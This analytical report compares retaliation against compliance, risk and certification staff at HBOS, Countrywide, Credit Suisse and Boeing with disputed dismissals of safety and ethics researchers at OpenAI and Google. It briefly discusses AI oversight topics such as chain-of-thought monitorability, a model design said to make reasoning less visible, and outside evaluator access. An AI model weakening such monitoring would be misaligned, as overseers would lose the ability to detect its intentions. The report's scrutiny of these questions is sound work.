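People under strain may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, which could explain part of the difference. These percentages also don't measure retaliation, since an officer might lie awake because her colleagues shun her or because she can't keep up with new regulations.

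### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore became head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, in 2002. He oversaw its executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, and reported to the chief financial officer. In a memo to Parliament, which the risk software company Kamakura reproduces, he wrote that he was also the person the FSA had approved to oversee compliance and prevent money laundering.

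Moore says he repeatedly warned the board that HBOS was taking excessive risks. According to the journalist Ian Fraser, Moore maintains that the chief executive, James Crosby, personally fired him in November 2004, after Moore presented research to the audit committee. Moore sued, and HBOS settled in 2005, so no tribunal ruled on why he lost his job. Professional Adviser reported that the bank also gagged him.

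HBOS commissioned the accounting firm KPMG to examine the matter, and KPMG found that the bank had not removed Moore for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions". According to The Herald, Crosby later told a parliamentary commission that the report was completely independent, and he denied removing Moore for being a source of challenge. Moore objected that KPMG was the bank's own auditor, the Sunday Herald reported. He had been a KPMG partner before joining HBOS, so the firm had ties to both sides, though only the bank was a paying client.

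Moore also rejected Crosby's explanation that he had been made redundant. He argued that the regulator required banks to fill his functions, so his job could not have become redundant. This argument is not conclusive, because a bank can reorganise and give a required function to somebody else. The choice of successor therefore matters, and Moore told Parliament that his replacement had never worked as a risk manager of any kind.

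The evidence about HBOS's risk function is firmer than the evidence about Crosby's motive. Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job* notes that in December 2004, a month after Moore says he was dismissed, the FSA found that group risk still lacked the necessary influence over the business. HBOS needed government capital in 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over. The parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that successive group risk directors had lacked experience of running a risk function. They also knew that their hopes of promotion depended on other parts of the bank, which gave them a reason not to annoy the divisions they were supposed to check.

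Crosby had meanwhile become deputy chairman of the FSA. He resigned in February 2009, after Moore's evidence became public.

### Eileen Foster at Countrywide

Unlike Moore, Eileen Foster obtained an official finding that her employer had retaliated against her. In March 2007, the American mortgage lender Countrywide promoted her to executive vice president and put her in charge of its mortgage fraud investigations. The Center for Public Integrity reported that, by her account, the company had already laid off several experienced investigators, and the rest had a growing number of complaints to handle.

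Foster's investigations revealed widespread fraud. She said that sales staff had inflated borrowers' incomes and falsified paperwork to push loans through, that management protected them, and that people who tried to report them lost their jobs. Bank of America bought Countrywide in July 2008 and dismissed her shortly afterwards.

Three years later, the US Department of Labor found that the bank had violated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It ordered the bank to reinstate Foster and pay her about $930,000, including back wages, damages and legal fees. The bank said it would challenge the order. It told the Los Angeles Times (2011) that it had dismissed her solely because of her management style, and a spokeswoman quoted in ABA Journal's *DOL Tells Bank of America to Rehire Countrywide Whistle-Blower Fired in 2008* mentioned complaints that Foster treated employees poorly. Foster's supporters said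 in a press release published by Common Dreams (2011) that she had refused almost $228,000 for her silence.

A finding by the department's investigators is much better evidence than an allegation, but an employer can still contest it before an administrative law judge. The bank's explanation is also hard to test, because someone who investigates colleagues for fraud will attract complaints about her manner even if she behaves well. Some of the complaints may be fair.

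### The risk staff at Credit Suisse

A company can weaken its enforcers without meaning to punish anyone. In March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when its client Archegos, an investment firm, could not pay what it owed. A committee of directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to find out why. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), based on more than 80 interviews, found that the bank's systems had identified the danger and that senior people had failed to act on it. It found no fraud or ill intent.

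Two teams were supposed to contain the risk. One worked inside the trading business, and the other was an independent credit risk department that set limits for each client. When the head of the first team died in February 2020, the business replaced him with an executive who had spent years in sales and marketing and had never held a risk post. He remained the bank's main contact with Archegos.

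That September, a credit risk analyst wrote that "a salesperson learning the role" was running the team. He added that everyone he trusted to push back had left. His supervisor agreed that the team was not managing Archegos properly, but when they followed up, the team told them it was making progress.

Archegos was far over its limits by then. In August 2020, the bank's estimate of how much it could lose if the client defaulted was almost $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. Both teams distrusted this figure because the bank had changed its method of calculation in January. But a second measure, based on a simulated market crash, was more than three times its limit.

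The business then asked the risk department to test Archegos against a milder crash scenario, in which shares in developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%. The department agreed, but Archegos still exceeded the limit. Early in 2021, the department lowered Archegos's credit rating but raised both of its limits.

In February 2021, the risk department proposed that Archegos put up another $1 billion as security. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million. Between 11 and 19 March, with the approval of both teams, the bank paid $2.4 billion to Archegos, which defaulted a week later.

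The people who might have resisted were fewer and less experienced than before. Of the 94 managing directors in the bank's risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, most of them involuntarily. The bank replaced them mainly by promoting existing staff. In the trading business's own risk team, the analyst covering Archegos was responsible for about 100 clients, compared with 15 to 20 in his previous job.

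The committee linked these departures to cost-cutting, so they were probably not retaliation. They may still have affected the remaining staff in a similar way, since the analyst who raised the alarm had few senior allies. Giving way was also dangerous, because the bank dismissed many employees from both the business and the risk function after the loss. A risk manager in this position knows that objecting will cause a quarrel, but can't be sure that the disaster will ever happen.

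### Boeing's certification engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises more than 1,000 Boeing employees to approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf. The law requires them to do this work independently of Boeing, although Boeing still pays them.

After the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, three surveys asked these employees about pressure. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* reports the main results, and Stars and Stripes (2021) gives the size of the FAA's sample.

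| Survey | Who took part | Reported interference or pressure | Feared retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2019 | Boeing safety engineers | 44% | 37% |
| FAA, 2021 | 32 staff, in interviews | 35% | No figure |
| Eugene Soltes for Boeing, 2022 | 71% of just over 1,000 engineers | Just under 14% | 24% |

The FAA's 35% is about 11 people and includes anyone whose experiences suggested that their surroundings did not support their independence. The fall from 44% to 14% looks like real progress, but it is unclear how much of it comes from differences in the questions asked. In 2022, 49% of the engineers said interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had got worse.

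Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, pointed out that about 20% of employees at a large multinational typically fear retaliation. By that standard, 24% seems almost normal, but the same level of fear could do more damage among people whose job is to object. Soltes also said that the engineers who perceived interference mostly cited past examples.

Congress ordered a deeper review, and an expert panel reported in 2024 after more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* is more specific about how Boeing could punish an engineer, though it gives no percentage for interference. The panel found that a reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but they remained in decisions about salary and whom to furlough first. Some engineers had little contact with their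 new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of her certification work.

*Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* (Gates, 2024) describes two engineers who insisted in 2022 that Boeing redo some analysis for new electronics on its 777 and 787 aircraft. Their union says managers objected because of the cost and delay. After six months the FAA backed the engineers, and Boeing had to redo the work. Both men then received negative performance reviews, which reduce pay rises and the chance of promotion.

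According to the union, the manager who wrote the reviews admitted writing them at the request of the managers who had lost the technical dispute. Boeing says its investigators interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation or interference. The FAA was investigating in April 2024. If the union's account is right, the FAA's support was enough for the engineers to win the dispute but did not protect them at their next review.

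The FAA found at least one case of direct pressure, in which a Boeing employee outside the certification unit pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. This was one of many violations for which the regulator proposed fines totalling $3.1 million, the most the law allowed. Boeing paid earlier this year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* reported in November that the FAA is returning more certification authority to the company. The independence of the unit's engineers is therefore becoming more important.

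### Career harm short of dismissal

Much of the harm in these cases is harder to prove than a dismissal. Often the event is documented but the reason for it is disputed.

| Form of harm | What is documented | What is only alleged or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker successor | Credit Suisse gave a risk post to a salesman with no risk experience. A parliamentary commission found that HBOS's risk directors lacked experience. | That HBOS chose Moore's successor to make the function weaker |
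| Changed reporting line or duties | Some Boeing engineers' new reporting lines existed only on paper. | Engineers' accounts of unrequested new assignments after they raised concerns |
| Poor performance review | Two Boeing engineers received negative reviews after the FAA backed them. | That other managers asked for the reviews as punishment |
| Poor reference | No case here | Nobody outside the two employers usually sees one |
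| Closed job market | The Department of Labor ordered Wells Fargo to compensate an employee for time out of banking. | That banks refused to hire Moore because he had spoken out |

Unlike the other harms, a weaker successor mainly hurts the company. Moore had already lost his job when HBOS replaced him. The remaining staff got a boss who knew less about risk, and they could see what kind of person the bank wanted in the job.

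Reporting lines can also leave an enforcer exposed even when no one changes them. Moore reported to the chief financial officer throughout his time at HBOS. Boeing's reform was supposed to stop its engineers from reporting to the managers whose work they checked, but some still did.

The Wells Fargo case is the best evidence of a closed job market. The US Department of Labor ordered the bank to reinstate a manager who had reported suspected fraud by his subordinates. The bank also had to clear his personnel file and pay about $5.4 million, including lost earnings for his years outside the industry. However, he was not a compliance officer, the bank could appeal, and the order does not show that other banks had agreed to avoid him. Wikipedia's *Paul Moore (banking manager)* describes Moore as shunned after his dismissal, but rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

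Bad references may be common and still leave almost no record, because a manager can hurt a former employee's chances in a short phone call, or just by sounding unenthusiastic. The absence of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that bad references aren't given.

### How close the comparison is

The three financial cases, like the lists of famous whistleblowers, can't show how often companies harm or weaken their enforcers. The Boeing surveys are better evidence of how often this happens because they cover a whole group of enforcers, including those who had no trouble.

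Enforcers in finance and aviation have more legal support than AI safety staff do. The FSA had approved Moore personally, Foster could complain under a federal statute, and the Boeing engineers could appeal to the FAA. Certain banking rules also restrict the removal of senior risk officers, although some whistleblower laws limit the awards that compliance staff can receive. If people with this support still lose their posts or get poor reviews after a dispute, an AI tester with less support is probably easier to punish.

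The shortage of experienced AI testers may partly make up for this. But only a few companies build the most capable models, whereas a compliance officer can look for work at thousands of firms.

The rules also differ between banks and AI companies. Falsifying income on a loan application is fraud at any bank, but most of the safety rules at an AI company are its own, and researchers can disagree in good faith about whether a test measures anything dangerous.

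Credit Suisse is the closest match in this respect. The bank set its own limits, staff had real doubts about one of the measures, and the business proposed a milder test when a client, Archegos, failed the usual one. An AI company could likewise replace a test that its model has failed with an easier one, and could have defensible technical reasons for doing so. Archegos exceeded its limit even on the milder test, so the analyst could still cite a breach. If the AI model passes the easier test, a tester who preferred the original can cite only her own judgement against the result.

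## Disputed dismissals at AI companies

No court or regulator appears to have investigated and published a conclusion about the best-known dismissals of safety and ethics staff at OpenAI and Google, as a government department did after Bank of America dismissed Eileen Foster. Outsiders have the two sides' statements, a few emails and some news reports, while the companies hold most of the evidence of why they acted.

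### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which describes their jobs and answers some of the allegations.

Korbak studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can detect a model's bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. He had been looking into why monitorability dropped in OpenAI's Astra models. He was also the technical contact for METR when it and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni tested models for misalignment (behaviour their developers did not intend) and took part in the breach investigation. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their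 models monitorable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model or training run is safe. She coined the word "pacing", which the July open letter calling for a slowdown made popular.

Korbak and Balesni were internal enforcers at least while they investigated the breach, since they had to find out what had gone wrong in their colleagues' tests. Wang's job is harder to classify. Working on safety cases is enforcement if a team can't continue training without a safety case, but OpenAI had only proposed that rule in late September.

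The letter claims that raising concerns and working with outside experts had been normal at OpenAI and had suddenly become dangerous, but it does not identify a single complaint that led to the dismissals. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a reprint of a later Journal article, describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

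The dismissals followed a search for the source of a leak. On 1 September the technology publication The Information published an article about Astra. The article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Journal's reporting. OpenAI set out to find the source, and that month its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

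The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin reports that the security team found their Signal chats with him were set to delete messages after a certain time, but Free Press Journal says that only some of the three had been messaging an outside researcher.

Each of the three says OpenAI gave a different reason for the dismissal.

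| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sending them |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | The access was left over from recruiting work, and she had asked for its removal |

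Korbak said on X that he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with the head of safety, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he got no details of what he had told METR or when, and NPR quotes him as saying "nothing was put in writing".

Wang admits that she opened one of the executive's sensitive emails. Korbak and colleagues write that she had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own. She opened the sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

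OpenAI has publicly given one general reason for the dismissals. On 1 October it said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

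The company gave slightly more detail to individual reporters. It told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach. It has not publicly identified the information, the policy or the dates.

### The case for OpenAI

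OpenAI needs to keep its model designs secret because a competitor that learns which design worked can skip months of failed experiments. The weights of a large model fill many computers and are hard to copy unnoticed, but an employee can explain a new design idea in a single message. Technical controls offer little protection against that, so the company has to rely on trust.

Leaks can also harm safety. News of a technique that makes models more capable and harder to monitor may encourage other companies to copy it. In their letter, the three deny being The Information's source and say the article undermined their efforts to limit such designs across the industry.

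OpenAI had other reasons to be nervous. Weeks before the dismissals, one of its engineers was arrested for allegedly bugging a meeting room that executives used, according to Free Press Journal. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, part of the case may have had little to do with the Hugging Face breach.

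Leak investigators normally look first at people who knew the secret and had contact with outsiders, so an honest investigation would probably have started with people like Korbak and Balesni. Korbak had studied the loss of monitorability in Astra, which was the subject of the article, and Balesni regularly discussed monitorability with people at other companies. For the same reason, an enforcer who studies a model's hidden weaknesses and works with outside evaluators will be an obvious suspect whenever one of those weaknesses becomes public.

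Korbak's permission to talk to METR also did not cover everything he knew. Nolan writes that OpenAI let METR and Redwood in for six days to investigate the breach. If Korbak told METR about an unreleased model design unrelated to the breach, he could have broken the rules even though talking to METR was his job. It is not known whether he shared such a design.

Disappearing messages make this harder to judge. An employer can reasonably object to them in work conversations with outsiders, because nobody can check afterwards what an employee sent. But many people use them for ordinary privacy. If 90% of leakers turn them on, and so do 30% of innocent employees who message outside researchers, then learning that an employee used them should raise a 10% estimate that the employee was leaking to 25%. The deleted messages might also have cleared the three.

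Support for pacing alone does not explain the dismissals well. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition, and OpenAI does not appear to have dismissed people for signing.

### Weighing the signs of pretext

Two of the four elements of retaliation are easy to establish here. Dismissal is an adverse action, and OpenAI knew about the work because it had assigned most of it. According to the letter, Balesni was coordinating his cross-company work with board members and senior executives. The disputed elements are whether the three did something that ought to be protected and whether it contributed to their dismissal.

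The timing fits both explanations. OpenAI may have been punishing contact with METR, which published its report on the breach in late August, or chasing a leak after The Information's article appeared on 1 September. The dismissals came less than three weeks after 12 September, when Sam Altman promised independent evaluators lasting access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's.

OpenAI's public explanation has stayed fairly consistent, which counts slightly in its favour, but "mishandling sensitive information" is so broad that it could cover almost any version of events. If, as Korbak says, a manager told him that OpenAI was dismissing him over METR, it is also unclear why the company avoided linking the dismissals to METR a week later. OpenAI may have wanted to protect a partner's reputation, the manager may have summarised a longer list of findings badly, or the company may have realised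 that the original reason sounded terrible.

The lack of a written reason is weak evidence of pretext when employment is at will, but privacy doesn't fully explain it. Although OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details from reporters, Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three directly. He predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual".

The three also mention a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared "board-level memo". They say nobody had asked them about it, so they could not respond to what they believe is a mistaken assumption. If the memo played a part in the decision, OpenAI might have discovered an error by asking them. But the rumour may have been only gossip that followed the decision, in which case it isn't evidence of why the company acted.

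Wang's explanation should be the easiest to check. Her first request to IT and her message reporting that she had opened the email would both be dated. If both records match her account, dismissing her for that one email looks disproportionate. OpenAI says the three broke its policies more than once, so it may have found that she opened other emails.

It is also odd that one investigation led to three dismissals for apparently different breaches. Before joining OpenAI, the three had worked together on a paper about why monitorability matters and how easily developers could lose it. A company that wanted to weaken the cause of monitorability would have had a reason to remove all of them. But people who work closely together share contacts and habits, so an honest investigation of one could easily have led to the others.

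The most useful missing fact is how OpenAI chose whose phones to examine. If it asked to see the personal phones of everyone who knew about the Astra design, the search was fair, even if intrusive. If it asked only people known for pushing outside oversight, the search would be a sign of retaliation, like the search of the tester's laptop in the earlier example. It would also help to know whether OpenAI found colleagues in other departments using disappearing messages with outsiders and, if so, what it did about them.

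The public evidence makes retaliation plausible but does not establish it. The three have given specific accounts that records could confirm or refute, while OpenAI has mostly given conclusions. That should somewhat lower an observer's confidence in OpenAI's version, but a company with a strong case might also withhold evidence that contains the designs it wants to protect.

### The House letter

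Within days, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter that used the phrase "apparent whistleblowers". It contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November.

Constantin reports that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

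An answer to the question about other dismissals could give outsiders the comparisons they lack. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, though it could have replied privately. A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, unlike a committee's subpoena.

A reply might not settle much either. OpenAI did answer a letter that Casar led in August about the Hugging Face breach. In a response published on 2 September, he called the answer "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

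The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. In November, OpenAI instead named METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni helped to found, among the four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. This is evidence against the theory that OpenAI wanted to get rid of outside evaluators in general. It is weaker evidence about the dismissals, because by then ending the work with METR would have looked like an admission. OpenAI may also have wanted outside evaluators whose access it controlled, without employees who talked to them informally.

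### The effect on remaining staff

Korbak et al. say that since the dismissals, former colleagues have become afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be routine. Wang wrote on X that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

These reports come from people with a grievance, though they also know the staff better than outsiders do. No survey of OpenAI's employees has tested the claim. The company maintains that staff have nothing to fear. In the internal memo it shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three's recommendations to let outside evaluators in, preserve monitorability, and keep an open dialogue with outside safety researchers.

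Much of the harm from Korbak's dismissal could come from the vagueness of OpenAI's explanation. Suppose an employee speaks to METR ten times a month. If she knows that OpenAI dismissed Korbak for sending METR a particular design document, she can avoid sending such documents and continue all ten conversations. If she knows only that OpenAI disliked how he communicated, she can't tell which conversations could get her dismissed. She may cancel the optional ones, copy a lawyer into the rest, and say less in each. The evaluators would learn less, even if OpenAI had an excellent reason to dismiss Korbak.

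The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do this without revealing anything about the three cases, for instance by stating which topics need approval, who gives it, and whether staff may use disappearing messages. Clear rules would also help OpenAI defend any future dismissal, because the employee could not claim that the rule was new.

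### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Wang wrote that OpenAI had pushed out others "under suspicious circumstances" before her and her colleagues. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company's reason was alleged leaking, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

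Aschenbrenner was closer to a whistleblower than to an internal enforcer, because security was not his job. He said on a podcast in June 2024 that he had written a memo the previous year arguing that OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign spies were badly inadequate. He said he later sent it to board members, and that the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

The alleged leak involved a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for advanced AI that the dismissed employee had shared with three outside researchers for comment. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), a commentary on the employee's account, relays that he shared it about six months before his dismissal, after removing confidential information. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028. He said the company had already discussed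 that timing publicly.

Aschenbrenner's most important claim, as *OpenAI #8* recounts it, is that at the meeting where OpenAI fired him, the company told him the security memo was the reason he was being fired and not just warned. If his account is accurate, it would satisfy even the but-for test, since the leak alone would have led only to a warning. OpenAI might reply that it was treating him as a repeat offender, but it would then need to justify the earlier warning, because his first offence would have been taking a security concern to the board.

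Mowshowitz wrote in June 2024 that he had seen no denial, but the following month an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his separation from the company. No recording or minutes of the meeting are public. Aschenbrenner's account is detailed and he gave it openly, but it is one person's memory of a conversation in which he had a large stake.

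In both this case and the 2026 case, OpenAI dismissed safety staff for sharing information with outside researchers, and the employees said they had removed anything sensitive. The similarity doesn't necessarily point to retaliation, because safety researchers consult outsiders more than most employees do and so will break confidentiality rules more often, by accident or otherwise.

### Ryan Beiermeister

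OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, for a stated reason unrelated to information. Her team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products and helped design ways to enforce them. She opposed the company's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story in February 2026, she told colleagues she feared the plan would harm users. She also doubted that OpenAI could keep the content away from teenagers.

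OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January, after she had taken a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Because her team helped enforce the usage rules, her objection looks more like enforcement than general criticism. But there is little public evidence of retaliation. The launch was planned for the first quarter of 2026, so her dismissal came when her opposition would have been most inconvenient. However, she had opposed the plan for months, and a dismissal at any point in that period would have looked suspicious.

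Retaliation is less likely if the colleague made the discrimination complaint before Beiermeister objected to the product, or without knowing that she had. It is still possible, because managers who want someone gone can treat a genuine complaint more harshly than usual. Foster's employer also cited her treatment of colleagues, and the Department of Labor still found in her favour. No outside body has published a finding on the complaint against Beiermeister or on her dismissal.

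### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Disputed dismissals at AI companies predate the current safety frameworks. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of the company's technology. They had no power to block a release, so they were mainly internal critics.

In November 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, or to take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. She also criticised Google's treatment of women and minority staff in an email to an internal group. On 2 December Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and cited the email as behaviour unfit for a manager. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

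Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, said that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of two weeks. Members of Gebru's team replied that almost half of such papers reached reviewers with a day's notice or less. If that figure is right, it is the best public evidence of unequal treatment in any of these cases. But it concerns Google's objection to the paper, whereas Google gave the email as its reason for ending Gebru's employment immediately.

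Mitchell then used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about inequality and about what had happened to Gebru.

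Her dismissal shows that an employee who wants to prove mistreatment has to collect documents, and that collecting them may break a rule the employer has good reasons to enforce. The Swedish doctors who reported Paolo Macchiarini faced the same difficulty. Google reviewed Gebru's departure internally and changed some of its policies, but did not publish the findings.

### What disclosure or a court could settle

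| Case | What came shortly before | Written reason | Procedure | Independent finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | METR's report and an article based on a suspected leak | Korbak says he got none; OpenAI's public statements are general | An internal investigation; the three say OpenAI never put some allegations to them | None known |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Her opposition to erotic content in ChatGPT | None public | Dismissal after a leave of absence; details not public | None known |
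| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | A security memo to the board and, by his account, a warning for sending it | None public | He describes questioning before his dismissal | None known |
| Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Her search for evidence about Gebru's treatment | Google's public statement cites conduct and security rules | A locked account and a month's investigation | None known |
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | A dispute over a paper and a critical email | An email, which Gebru made public | Immediate end of employment | None; Google's internal review is unpublished |

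OpenAI could settle part of the dispute over Wang by releasing the IT requests and access logs, with her consent and without the contents of the email. It could also say how many people it questioned in its leak investigation and how it selected them. Neither disclosure would reveal a model design.

Other questions could be answered only by sworn testimony. Greenblatt could testify about what the researchers told him, which may be the only way to learn what the deleted messages contained. The managers involved in the decision would have to say whether contact with METR came up and whether anyone proposed a warning instead. In Aschenbrenner's case, a court could ask the people in the room whether they mentioned the security memo.

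A court might never rule on OpenAI's motive in the 2026 case. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California law protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Nolan quotes him as reserving judgement on whether OpenAI acted rightly. If the researchers sued and a court considered only their contact with outside groups relevant, it might reject the claim on that basis. Complaints they made inside the company could give them a better case.

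Devin Kim sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2026. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, but a lawsuit can force an employer to hand over emails and make its managers answer questions. Many such disputes end before that happens, either in private arbitration or in a settlement like Paul Moore's with HBOS.

Regulators may uncover some of the evidence while investigating something else. Nolan reports that California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks in the same week as the dismissals. If the subpoena covers messages between OpenAI and METR about the Hugging Face breach, the state could learn what Korbak was permitted to tell METR, even though it was not investigating why he lost his job.

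## Sidelining, resignation and exit agreements

Sidelining means taking away an enforcer's resources, access or influence while she keeps her job. She may no longer be invited to release meetings, or may have to start asking another team for computing time. She has no dismissal letter to show a lawyer or a journalist, and she may not be sure herself that anyone meant to exclude her.

### Telling sidelining from ordinary reorganisation

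AI companies frequently reorganise their teams, often to save money or speed up a product. The new organisation chart rarely shows whether a change weakened the team that enforces safety rules. To tell, an outsider would need to know what happened to that team's budget, access to models, unfinished work, and authority to make, block or delay decisions.

Suppose a company has 12 testers who share 500 machines and run 40 tests on each new model. It splits the testers among three product groups without cutting anyone's pay. If they still run 40 tests and report the results to whoever approves releases, little has changed except where they sit. If they must now ask the head of each product for machines and manage only 15 tests, the company has sidelined them, even if it sincerely says the move brings safety closer to the product.

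A change in a team's budget means little unless it is compared with changes in other teams' budgets. A 30% cut to the testing team is ordinary if every team lost 30%. A team can also lose decision rights while its budget grows. For example, the company could give the testers twice as many machines but move their deadline to the week after the release, when their results can no longer delay it.

Sidelining a team is retaliation only if the company does it because the team enforced a rule. Credit Suisse's job cuts left its risk analysts with few senior allies, but probably no one meant to punish them. Timing is usually weaker evidence of motive than it is after a dismissal, because a team can lose influence over a year, with no single date to compare with a complaint.

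### What AI ethics workers told researchers

A team may also have little influence from the start. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies with 6,000 employees or more. These workers checked products for harms such as unfair treatment of some groups of users. Most could not order a change before a launch, so they were closer to advisers than enforcers.

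The interviews revealed three main barriers. The first was that companies prioritized product launches. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changes were most expensive. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

The second barrier was performance metrics. Product teams had targets for revenue or user numbers, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that limiting a harmful feature would save more money than it cost, and he never saw any. When ethics workers offered engineers a tool for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they needed, and often nobody could say. Safety frameworks at AI companies partly solve this problem by setting some thresholds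 in advance.

The third was frequent reorganisation. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Because ethics workers had little formal authority, they relied on persuading people they knew, and each reorganisation broke up those relationships. A company can therefore weaken such a team without meaning to, by reorganising as often as technology companies normally do.

Several participants described personal risk. One man had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he realised he would be the one to spot a problem just before a launch and would then "basically need to be the whistleblower", with no protection. Another said it was risky to be loud about slowing down, because the company's process had no place for it. Many thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds and mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

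The interviewees described risks they felt, and the study did not count cases of retaliation. They also described most colleagues as agreeable. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment for every product and had a committee review the sensitive ones, and they usually approved of this.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get these 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four who took part refused to be recorded. If the most frightened people stayed away, the study understates the fear, although people with a grievance may have been more eager to talk. The researchers separately asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team at their own company.

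### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has closed or reorganised several teams whose work included safety since 2024. The teams did quite different jobs, though news reports often list them together.

| Team | Its job | What happened | The staff or work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024, after both leaders left | Other research teams took over the work |
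| AGI Readiness | Advice on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for advanced AI | Closed in October 2024, when its leader resigned | Staff moved to other teams |
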